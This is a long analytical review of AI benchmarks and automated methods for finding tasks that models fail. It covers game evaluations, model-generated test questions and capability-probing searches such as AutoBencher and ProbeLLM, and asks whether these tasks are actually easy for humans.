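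Their broader objection to fully automatic generation is that the games may lack meaningful structure or stop resembling anything people do. They contrast their work with gg-bench, a collection of games produced without a human designer. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model invents each game and writes its code, and software agents learn to play it by competing against themselves. The test measures how often a language model beats these agents. This method can supply new games on demand, but a model's loss to a trained agent does not show that an ordinary person would have won.

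In AI GameStore, the people in the loop were the researchers themselves. They believe online participants could do the job but have not yet tried this. They asked two MIT undergraduates to play 30 of the games and propose new variants. In one of these games, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the variant, the cat chases the mouse around the whole scene whenever it has a clear view. A person proposed this change and a language model implemented it. The researchers did not include the variants in the evaluation.

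Later work has automated more of the testing. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) uses checklists written by people to compare ways of writing games with GPT-5.4. Games that the model wrote directly met 31.6% of the requirements, while those made with a method named Play2Code met 72.3%. GPT-5.5 graded the games, and two other models ranked the methods in the same order. Agents may therefore be able to do much of the work of finding broken features, but the checklists don't measure whether people find a game easy.

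Human raters in *AAAWorld* (2026) gave the easiest group of games by Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than Sonnet 4.5, about 30 points out of 100. The average for playability alone was about 8 out of 25. The project aims to produce big-budget games from a single prompt, so its raters were probably stricter than someone testing a casual puzzle would be. Still, the low scores suggest that human players are needed to test the games even when a better model writes them.

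### The human study and the scoring

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes each, so every game had about ten or eleven players. They then rated how fun and how challenging each game was.

A model's score on a game is its number of points as a percentage of the median person's:

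score = 100 × (model's points ÷ median person's points).

A model that gets 30 points where the median person gets 60 therefore scores 50. The researchers raise scores below 1 to 1 and lower scores above 10,000 to 10,000. They combine the games with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. For scores of 100, 20 and 1, the ordinary average is about 40, but the geometric mean is 12.6. The geometric mean stops a few very high scores from dominating the result, but it gives great weight to games in which a model gets almost nothing.

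### How the models did

GPT-5.2 came first with 8.5, or 8.26 in the paper's more detailed results:

| Model | All 100 games | Ten public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.26 | 6.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.74 | 5.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.49 | 8.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.07 | 6.27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.13 | 5.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.91 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.68 | 2.53 |

The differences between the top six were not statistically significant. It is curious that GPT-5.2 did hardly better than much smaller models.

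A score of 8.5 combines near-total failure on some games with better results on the rest, so it isn't the percentage of a person's points that a model typically gets. Each model scored less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games. On most of the others it got between 10% and 30%, and on a handful it beat the median person. Suppose a model scores the minimum of 1 on 35 games and 27 on each of the other 65. Its geometric mean is 27^0.65, or about 8.5. If the 35 low scores were actually zeros and the researchers had set the minimum at 0.1, the same performance would give 3.8. The choice of minimum is partly arbitrary and affects the overall score, but it doesn't change the finding that models failed almost completely on a large share of the games.

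The models played well mostly in simple games that reward quickly executing an obvious strategy. In many other games, they scored some early points and then stalled, while people kept improving.

Models did worst on games that require memory, planning or "world model learning" (working out rules that the instructions omit). They also did worse as a game combined more abilities. The memory result is the least certain because at most 20 of the 100 games need any memory. The average memory rating across all 100 is 0.20, so the ratings add up to about 20.

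*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games in which the player has to discover the rules, provides better evidence about hidden rules. A Gemini model beat 18 of the games without being given the rules and 69 when it had them, so nearly all of its failures came from not discovering the rules rather than from being unable to apply them.

### Pauses and slow reactions

People played in real time, but the harness paused the game every second for the models. At each pause, a model received the game's description, recent screenshots, a record of its latest actions and its own notes. It then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. A game ended when the model won or after 120 such turns.

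This arrangement may be unfair to models in fast games. A person playing Flappy Bird, in which a bird must flap through narrow gaps, can correct a bad flap immediately, but a model has to commit to a full second of flaps before it sees the result of the first.

Ying and colleagues reply that the leading models' scores hardly changed when the comparison included only games that need little timing or coordination, typically puzzles and turn-based strategy games. This is good evidence that slow reactions do not explain most of the gap. In a puzzle like Water Sort, a model can make one pour and wait for the next screenshot, and most people probably couldn't make 120 pours in two minutes.

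The pauses also help the models, which typically spent at least 20 minutes on a game that people played for two minutes. *GameWorld* (2026), another collection of games for testing agents, also pauses play so that scores reflect the quality of decisions rather than their speed. Ying and colleagues accept the pauses for now, but argue that a system with human-level intelligence should eventually perceive, think and act at a human pace.

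The reply about timing does not rule out other problems with the harness, such as inadequate notes. The ARC-AGI-3 games show how much a harness can matter. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a harness named Kepler that writes hypotheses about a game's rules as programs and checks them against what has happened. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 25 public ARC games, although the harness's author had developed it on those same games. Because its notes were basic, AI GameStore may have underestimated its seven models, especially on hidden rules and memory.

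### Challenging games and easy tasks

Participants rated the games' difficulty at 59 out of 100 on average, though Ying and colleagues describe most of them as easy, casual games that people can learn almost instantly. Both can be true of a game like Water Sort. Its rules take seconds to learn, but the specification requires later levels to be harder, so even a good player eventually struggles.

The researchers want games that are neither trivial nor too demanding, but they do not require that everyone be able to win. They compare a model with a typical person who has the same amount of playing time. A challenging game suits that purpose, but a model's low score relative to people does not make the game easy for humans. The scoring has no pass mark, and if the median person's score were used as one, about half of the participants would fail by definition.

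The games in which models scored below 1 are more promising. At least half of the people who played such a game got over 100 times as many points as the model. Perhaps they finished the first level and the model did not. A designer could then make that level a separate task and count how many people finish it within two minutes. If only half did, that would be too few to call the task easy for most people.

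Other collections confirm that a game people can play may still be hard for them. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that 15 first-time players succeeded at 76.5% of the easy tasks in its test, PlayerBench, but only 11.8% of the very hard ones. Every game in *DiG-bench* was beaten by at least one person on a first attempt, but some attempts took more than an hour.

### Newer models

Anyone can test a newer model on the ten public games, while the researchers keep the other 90 private to limit training on them. Ten games are too few for a precise score, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.06 to 16.90. Ying and colleagues consider the ten representative of the full set, and the models' scores on the two are similar. But the public games have an average planning rating of 2.20, compared with 0.95 for the full set. A newer model that is better at planning could therefore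 improve more on the public games than on the rest.

Nobody appears to have published AI GameStore scores for the leading models of late 2026. These models' results on other games suggest that the early scores are badly out of date. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the 70 games in *DiG-bench*, whose main difficulty is finding hidden rules. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which uses generated strategy games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's measured decisions were as good as the best available move. These games test strategy rather than visual perception or timing, so the result may not carry over to platform games.

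Progress on visual games looks less complete. The strongest commercial models reach about 60% progress on PlayerBench. *Inside Arkadium's GameLab* (2026), a GamesBeat article sponsored by the games company Arkadium, describes tests that Tenenbaum and Ying, two of the AI GameStore researchers, took part in. ChatGPT tried 16 times in a row to put a block into a space where it did not fit. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly tried to fit a 12-letter crossword answer into ten squares, even after identifying the mistake. The article gives no success rates for models or people, so these examples show that such mistakes still happened in 2026 but not how common they were.

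## Test questions written by language models

A written question needs no levels, controls or graphics, so a language model can produce one far more quickly than a game. The model can also choose the topic, supply the answer key and write the program that marks the answers. Designers still have to set the goal, and they usually ask for questions that other models fail, which a program can measure. It is harder to require that people find the questions easy, because people have to try them first.

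### HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

Each question in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives the start of a video caption or how-to article and asks which of four endings comes next. The true ending comes from the original text, so the answer key needs no extra work. A language model wrote the three wrong endings. In one question, a wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

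The researchers chose the wrong endings by a method called adversarial filtering:

1. The writing model produces many more wrong endings than the questions need.
2. The researchers pick 80% of the questions at random and use them to train a second model, the filter, to recognise true endings.
3. They run the filter on the other 20% and replace the wrong endings that it rejects easily.
4. They split the questions again and repeat the process until the filter's accuracy stops falling.

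Some of the same researchers had used this method for an earlier collection, *SWAG* (2018), with a simpler writing model and a filter based only on style. The filter's accuracy fell from 60% to near chance, while people scored 88%. But Google's BERT model soon reached 86%. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still got 75% right when given the endings without the start of the passage. It had apparently learned to recognise the writing model's style.

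HellaSwag used stronger models, with OpenAI's GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtering them. On the video captions, filtering reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to 25.5%, about the same as guessing, but people got only 60% right. Many of the wrong endings that BERT-Large failed to detect evidently sounded plausible to people too. The how-to articles worked better, with people scoring 93.5% and BERT-Large 41.1%. Their endings are about three times as long, which leaves more room for an obvious mistake.

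Crowd workers then saw each true ending among five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced wrong endings that the workers rated as realistic. The researchers kept the 70,000 questions on which people were most likely to choose the true ending. On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%.

The human score is the accuracy of the majority answer from five people, which tends to be higher than one person's accuracy. If five people were each right 82% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 95.6% of the time. People tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so a typical person probably does better than 82%, but the published score does not show how much better.

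Zellers and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a billion hours of training on one graphics card to match people, unless algorithms improved. OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four years after the test appeared. In one of the original experiments, the researchers had filtered with a smaller version of BERT, and BERT-Large still got 63% right, so the filter gave only limited protection against a stronger model.

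### AutoBencher

People decided what HellaSwag would test. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) let a language model choose the topics too, and expressed their goals as quantities that a program can calculate.

A topic first has to be important. For factual questions, this means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Among the important topics, the program looks for the highest value of

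novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. The factor of 10 makes it similar in size to the other two measures. Novelty measures how badly older tests predict the ranking of the models on this topic. It equals 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, so it is 0 when the predicted ranking is exactly right.

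Suppose three models get 55%, 50% and 45% of the questions on a topic right, in the predicted order. Novelty is 0, difficulty is 0.45 and separability is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.033. Separability is multiplied by 10, so the topic's total is 0 + 0.45 + 0.33 = 0.78.

GPT-4 Turbo runs the search in rounds:

1. It proposes five topics within a subject such as history.
2. The program drops those that are not important enough.
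3. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 Turbo receives relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers based on them.
4. A weaker model answers the questions without the articles.
5. GPT-4 Turbo sees that model's accuracy on every topic so far and proposes five new topics, aiming for lower accuracy.

After eight rounds, the program calculates the total for every topic, using 17 models, and GPT-4 Turbo writes several hundred questions on the best one. (Other systems search a branching tree of topics for failure modes instead of keeping a single list.)

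The source articles let GPT-4 Turbo write questions that it could not have answered without them. When Li and colleagues had it write economics questions without the articles, the best tested model answered all of them correctly. For mathematics questions, GPT-4 Turbo calculates the answers with Python code, which the tested models cannot use. Human reviewers judged about 5% of the reference answers wrong.

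These are the best model's error rates on AutoBencher's questions and on existing questions written or assembled by people:

| Subject | Existing questions | AutoBencher without step 5 | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 25.7% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 38.6% | – | 51.4% |
| Several languages | 60.6% | – | 11.3% |

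Telling GPT-4 Turbo which topics had been hard clearly helped. The paper states that the improvements hold in every subject, but the multilingual questions were much easier for models than the existing ones. The comparison also somewhat favours AutoBencher in history, economics and science, because the existing questions are multiple-choice and a model can guess.

Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the topics, not from quirks in how GPT-4 Turbo writes questions. They tested this by having crowd workers write challenging questions on the same topics. The best model's error rate on those questions was 26.9% in history and 13.0% in economics, higher than on the existing questions but far below the 44.0% and 32.1% on AutoBencher's questions. In science it was 26.8%, lower than on the existing questions. The topics therefore seem to explain only part of the difficulty, and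 GPT-4 Turbo's choice of questions seems to explain the rest.

One AutoBencher question, about a mass extinction 250 million years ago, asks how far the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter was below normal. Hardly anyone could answer that without looking it up. AutoBencher's formula does not penalize such questions, and a search for questions that models get wrong will tend to find ones that most people would get wrong too. Crowd workers rated the questions' importance and checked answers against the articles, but nobody measured how many questions people could answer.

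Agents can now build programming tests in a similar way. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that turns a written specification into a set of runnable software problems, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per problem. Bouzenia and Pradel caution that a problem that runs is not necessarily valid, so validity still needs checking.

### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) consists of 801 written descriptions of pictures for AI systems to draw. The researchers instructed their agents to look for mistakes that a person would spot immediately.

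One description given to image models is of an amateur football ground where a board shows two results, Swifts 1–1 Otters and Otters 2–0 Badgers. By local tradition, the captain of the bottom team celebrates while the top team's substitutes hold their heads in their hands. The description gives each team's shirt colour but not its place in the table. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none. The celebrating captain must therefore wear the Badgers' purple, but image models tend to show the winners celebrating.

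Hu and colleagues first wrote examples by hand. Some were descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 failed to draw correctly, such as exactly 37 red sweets scattered on a table. Others looked hard, such as three meshing gears after one has turned, but the model drew them correctly. They concluded that a task is weak if a language model can work out the final picture and describe it in simple words, because the image model then only has to follow the new description.

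An agent running on Claude Opus 5 invented the tasks. Its instructions told it to start from a real scene, such as a workplace, a sport or a document, rather than from a trick chosen in advance. It then had to find a strict requirement whose violation would be obvious at a glance to someone who does that work. Only after that could it consider whether the requirement was difficult for models. A layperson also had to be able to tell a right picture from a wrong one at a glance. The agent could not make a task harder just by adding objects, rows or decimal places, as difficulty settings usually do.

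Three tests were meant to show whether the difficulty lay where the agent claimed:

1. Give the model the number that the description withholds. If the task becomes easy, it tests arithmetic.
2. Reduce the number of objects to five. If the task becomes easy, it tests counting.
3. Replace an unusual rule with the normal one. If the task stays hard, the unusual rule is not the reason.

For the football picture, the third test would show the top team's captain celebrating. If models still failed, they might be misreading the results or mixing up the shirts. Hu and colleagues do not report how many ideas these tests eliminated.

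The 801 tasks came from about 1,600 ideas. The rejected ideas include poor ones and ones that were too easy for the five image models used for screening, but there is no separate count for each. A task could stay if the models' average score was below 35 out of 100, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero, as long as fewer than three models got full marks. The researchers say this keeps tasks that some models can solve. But the rule as published does not require any model to solve a task, so it could also keep one that is impossible or that the grader always marks wrong.

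Claude Opus 5 also wrote a grading program for each task. If the picture should show 23 dice that add up to 131, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each die and reads the number on it. A script then counts the boxes and adds the numbers. Under the strict score, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement:

| System | All tasks | Tasks with a hidden calculation | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
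| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 58.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 37.5% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, description rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 38.1% | 11.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 18.4% |

Rewriting the description more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score. On tasks with a hidden calculation, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Hu and colleagues had told the agent to avoid such tasks, but many evidently passed their tests. Rewriting did not help with the spatial tasks, so they are better evidence of a limit in the model's drawing ability.

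An ordinary person could not produce most of these pictures, certainly not as realistic photographs in a few minutes. The tasks are therefore not easy for humans in the usual sense, though people should find it easy to check the results. Even checking is sometimes difficult. For example, one task gives a chemical formula as a string of letters and brackets and asks for the molecule's structure, which few laypeople could verify.

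Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people to check the automatic grader, not whether the tasks were easy. Three people answered each of 365 questions about finished pictures, and the grader agreed with the majority 95.3% of the time. Most of these were small questions taken from the grading programs, which do the arithmetic and supply any specialist knowledge, so the agreement does not show that a layperson can judge a whole picture at a glance.

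The same study does suggest a more promising kind of task, which is to ask whether a finished picture is correct. On 117 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer as people only 68.4% of the time from the picture alone. With boxes and guide lines drawn on the picture, agreement rose to 91.5%. Such tasks might therefore be easy for people and hard for models. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old, inexpensive model, and newer ones may do much better.

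### Tasks that change with the models

GenOlympiad's tasks are fixed once they pass the selection. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, keep rewriting theirs as the tested models change. They want to produce a group of small models with complementary skills, and the tasks are a means to that end. In each of 50 rounds, their program merges the weights of existing models into new ones and favours models that solve what stronger ones cannot. Every five rounds, a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes new tasks:

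1. It receives an existing task, along with three others for inspiration. If the current models find the task too easy, it has to write a harder one, and if they find it too hard, an easier one. Otherwise it writes a new variant.
2. It writes the new task together with a Python function that marks the answers. It then attempts the task itself and corrects any errors that this reveals.
3. A judging model compares the task with the three most similar ones and rejects it if it adds too little.
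4. The program removes any task that none of the models can solve and puts back the task from which it came.

The last step, which deletes tasks that every model fails, makes sense in training because those tasks cannot show which models are better. It also removes many tasks with faulty answer keys. But in a search for tasks that humans find easy and AI fails, it would delete the best results, such as a puzzle that a child could solve and none of the models could.

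The instructions for making a task harder have a similar drawback. The suggested changes are more reasoning steps, more constraints, more advanced concepts or a more precise answer, and these usually make a task harder for people too.

Qwen2.5-72B must estimate how difficult each task is for people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The program includes this number in the text it uses to find similar tasks, so the number can affect whether a task counts as new. It is not used to decide whether the next task should be harder or easier. Dai and colleagues did not compare the estimates with how people performed.

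Three experts reviewed a sample of the tasks for correctness, novelty and creativity, but not for ease. They judged 97.8% to be correct, meaning that the instructions were clear and the task was possible. Their review did not focus on the marking code, which can be wrong. One published task is to write a program that finds the longest sequence of letters appearing in the same order in two lists. For the list A, B, C, D, E and its reverse, the stored answer is all five letters, but the correct answer is any single letter.

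### What it would take to aim for ease

The four systems treat ease for people differently:

| System | What it selects for in models | Ease for people |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Wrong endings that fool the filter | Part of the selection, through workers' ratings |
| AutoBencher | Errors, spread and unexpected rankings | Absent |
| GenOlympiad | Low scores on five image models | Requested in the prompt, but only for checking pictures |
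| Dai and colleagues | Tasks that at least one model solves | Estimated by a model, but not an aim |

A formula like AutoBencher's could easily include a term for human accuracy, but measuring that accuracy would be slow. One AutoBencher run tests about 20 topics with 50 questions each. If four people answered every question and spent 1.5 minutes on each, as in Humanity's First Exam, the run would need 100 hours of human work. Testing ten questions per topic would reduce this to 20 hours, but the search would still have to wait for people after every round.

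Having a model estimate how hard tasks are for people would be much faster than testing people, but even fairly accurate estimates could mislead. Suppose that a search finds 1,000 tasks that models fail, that 50 of them are easy for people, and that the model's estimates are right 90% of the time for both easy and hard tasks. The model would label 45 of the easy tasks as easy, but also 95 of the 950 hard ones. Only about a third of the tasks labelled easy would be easy for people.

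## Automated search for what a model cannot do

AutoBencher searched for topics on which models do poorly and then had a model write hundreds of questions on the best one. Capability red-teaming can also search for individual questions. The search space is then every question the generator could write, the budget is a number of questions or an amount of money, and the reward is a failure that is confirmed when the answer is checked.

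Such a search finds more failures than random testing when failures cluster. If a model fails 5% of all questions, 500 random ones will produce about 25 failures. If it fails 40% of the questions on one topic, and the search finds that topic after 100 questions and draws the other 400 from it, the 500 questions will produce about 165 failures.

### One model explores another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one language model, the "scientist", invented tasks for another, the "subject". GPT-4o filled both roles in the main experiment. In each round, the scientist was given a sample of earlier tasks and wrote a new task family with two instances and code to mark the answers. It could revise the family based on the subject's results. A filter then compared the family with its five nearest neighbours and kept it only if GPT-4o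 judged it "interestingly new".

After 5,000 rounds, 1,330 families remained. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family kept.

This search rewards novelty rather than failure, and GPT-4o succeeded on about 88% of the tasks. A few of the tasks it failed look trivial for people. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. Another published failure is more doubtful. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. Most people would probably write "Cat", but a literal reader could defend GPT-4o's answer because capitalising the words had already removed the lower-case "dog".

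Lu and colleagues surveyed people with experience of chatbots, who had up to two minutes for each task. The respondents judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic verdicts (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated each task from "very easy" to "very difficult", without trying to solve it. The success rate they gave GPT-4o fell steeply as their difficulty ratings rose.

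The survey did not help identify the striking failures. Participants called GPT-4o's success or failure surprising on 37% of the tasks, which was too many to be useful. GPT-4o's own predictions of what people would find surprising were also unreliable, so the researchers chose their examples by hand.

### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards its search for finding questions that the tested model fails. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. Each node of the tree is a question, stored with its correct answer and the tested model's answer. The nodes below it are new questions that the generator derived from it.

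The search keeps two trees. In the Macro tree, the generator receives a few questions that represent the topics covered so far and must write one on a new topic. In the Micro tree, it explores a known weakness by changing details of an earlier question, such as a name or a quantity.

Before each question, the program gives both trees a score and picks the higher one:

score = E/N + β × √(ln P / N).

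N is the number of questions the tree has produced so far, E is how many of them the model failed, and P is the number of questions from both trees together. The first term favours a tree that has produced many failures. The second favours one that the program has tried less often, and β sets the weight of this second term. Within the chosen tree, the program uses the same formula to choose which earlier question to build on.

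In this invented example, β is 0.5. The Micro tree contains a question that the model failed, "How many days after 27 February 2024 is 3 March 2024?" The answer is five, because 2024 is a leap year. The program has asked ten questions so far.

| Next question | Macro failures | Micro failures | Macro score | Micro score | Choice | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | Micro | right |
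| 12th | 1 of 4 | 2 of 7 | 0.64 | 0.58 | Macro | right |
| 13th | 1 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 0.55 | 0.58 | Micro | wrong |
| 14th | 1 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 0.56 | 0.66 | Micro | – |

For the 11th question, the generator changes the year to 2023, and the model correctly answers four. This lowers the Micro score, so the program tries a new topic, finding the longest word in a sentence. The model gets that right too. The program returns to dates and changes the year to 2100. The model answers five, but the correct answer is four, because 2100 is not a leap year. The Micro score rises, and the program stays with dates.

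The 13th question also shows how such a search can go wrong. The program found a question that the model fails, but it may not be easy for humans, because many people do not know that most century years are not leap years and would make the same mistake.

### Checking answers and grouping failures

ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite correct answer. While writing a question and working out its answer, the generator can search the web and run Python code. In the date example, it could calculate the number of days instead of relying on recall. If its code still fails after three retries, the program discards the question without counting it toward the budget. A language model then compares the tested model's answer with the stored one.

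Five computer science students audited a sample drawn from all the generated questions. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% of the stored answers correct. They agreed with the automatic marking every time. As with any model screening, wrong stored answers are probably more common among the recorded failures than in the sample.

The program then sorts the failures into failure modes, which are groups of mistakes with a common cause:

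1. A language model describes what went wrong in each failure.
2. Another model turns the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program finds dense groups and leaves the remaining failures unassigned.
4. A language model sees a few typical failures from each group. It also sees some from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. From these it writes a description of the weakness.

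The pairs in the last step help show how far a weakness extends. If the model failed on the year 2100 but handled 2023 and 2024, the description should mention century years rather than dates in general.

### Experiments with ProbeLLM

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. The searches started from five existing tests: MMLU (academic subjects), SuperGLUE (reading and language), MBPP (short Python programs), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag. Each model got 500 generated questions, 100 per test, at an average cost of less than 10 cents a question.

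The published error rates imply that the number of failures ranged from about 185 for GPT-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, to 400 for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 209 failures, and roughly half of them fell into ten groups. Its failures on the original tests formed only four groups.

For comparison, the researchers ran two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, again with GPT-5.2 as the generator. AutoDetect summarises a model's errors as topics and writes harder questions on those topics. PAIR normally rewrites prompts until a model produces harmful output, but the researchers adapted it to look for wrong answers.

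| Starting test | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The figures are the share of generated questions that Llama got wrong. ProbeLLM is clearly ahead, but the reason is less clear. The researchers concede that PAIR has a different purpose and serves only as a reference point. AutoDetect differs from ProbeLLM in both its tools and its search. A fairer test of the tree search would compare ProbeLLM with a program that uses the same generator and tools but picks questions without tree search. None of the published comparisons does this.

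A higher error rate does not always mean a better search. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 32% of them on average. When the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, GPT-5.2 failed 46%. The other three models in this comparison also did worse on Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method works with different generators. Llama may have found more weaknesses, but it may also have written more unclear questions or wrong answer keys, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

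The failures can also serve as training data. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of questions the models had failed and questions they had answered correctly. The models' scores on error-prone questions improved, with the largest gains at 150 to 200 examples, and their scores on the ordinary tests stayed stable.

### Sibling tasks for agents

A single failure may be due to one odd question or to a persistent weakness. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested which explanation holds for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. It started from 14 tasks in areas such as data processing, customer service, medicine and law. A language model built new versions of these tasks, each with a working environment, a program that checks the result and a reference solution.

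When an agent fails, a model reads the record of its actions and proposes a cause. Suppose the agent adds up some sales figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. The model might propose that the agent treats the calculation as the end of the job. The search program then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. In one, the agent might have to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again stops before saving the file, the explanation gains support.

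Judging an explanation requires at least three sibling tasks. The mistake counts as a habit of the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. Multiple attempts at the same sibling task count once.

The search produced 239 explanations and had the budget to begin testing 119 of them:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The mistake recurred in no sibling | 48 |
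| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred, and only 21% met the standard for a habit. Someone who collects single failures and gives each a plausible explanation will therefore often be wrong about what the model cannot do. (A mistake that fails to recur may still be a real one, since the explanation may simply have named the wrong trigger.)

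Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness. The harness again affected the results. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its attempts with one harness, but in 12% to 13% with three others.

Building valid tasks was difficult. In 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed the task or doing nothing passed it. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the candidates that passed these checks. Its most common objection, in 565 rounds, was that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. Even after this filtering, six of the 20 finished environments that the researchers inspected by hand had a wrong expected answer or an unclear format requirement.

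Most of these tasks are too specialised to be easy for humans, but some of the mistakes agents make on them are elementary. In one failure mode, the agent keeps planning a necessary action but never performs it. In another, it keeps researching until time runs out and never creates the requested file. Sibling tasks could help isolate such mistakes. ProbeAgent changes the setting to test its explanations, not to make the tasks easier, but a designer could keep whatever triggers the failure, replace the specialist work with something anyone can do, and see whether the agent still fails.

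### Drift towards questions that people find hard

ProbeLLM's selection rule counts only failures, so it favours whatever the model fails at most often, whether or not people find it easy. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical argument that, with a large enough budget, the search approaches the highest failure rate available. This is useful for finding failures of any kind, but it can be a drawback when the goal is to find tasks that are easy for people.

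Suppose a model fails 2% of everyday questions and 30% of specialist ones. If a program divides 500 questions equally between the two, it will find about 5 everyday failures and 75 specialist ones. If it learns to make 90% of its questions specialist ones, it will find about 136 failures instead of 80, but only about one will be an everyday question.

ProbeLLM's results suggest that this happens in practice. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. Huang and colleagues observe that newer models fail in increasingly narrow areas of science. One of GPT-5.2's failure groups concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for studying unpaired electrons. The paper presents two failure modes in detail, and both involve tasks that few people could do without training: designing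 a database for a library and carrying out a chain of operations on 32-bit numbers.

The starting tests explain part of this. MMLU and MBPP already require academic knowledge or programming, so a search that starts from them is unlikely to find human-easy tasks. HellaSwag is a better starting point, since people find most of its questions easy. But in searches that started there, 56% to 82% of the new questions came from the Macro tree, whose instructions are to move to different topics.

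The choice of generator can also cause drift, even without a reward for failure. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the tasks became more abstract, and many concerned subjects such as quantum-inspired biology or languages for imaginary species. Some of these tasks make it hard to say what a correct answer would be, let alone whether most people could give one.

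All three systems have some protection against faulty or ambiguous tasks, but much less against hard ones:

- **Automated Capability Discovery** asks the scientist to estimate each task's difficulty for people from 1 to 5. The estimate helps the program find similar tasks, but no rule requires a low number.
- **ProbeLLM** uses tools to check answers and accepts only questions with a definite one. Its human auditors judged whether a question was answerable in this sense, not whether an ordinary person could answer it.
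- **ProbeAgent** requires a reference solution that works, and it tries to preserve the original question. This second rule addresses another kind of drift: in one case, a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines had turned into an unrelated programming task. A working solution shows that a task is possible, however, not that it is easy.

None of the three projects had people attempt the tasks it found, so we don't know what share of them most people could solve. Lu and colleagues came closest by collecting difficulty ratings, but these measure only how hard a task looks.

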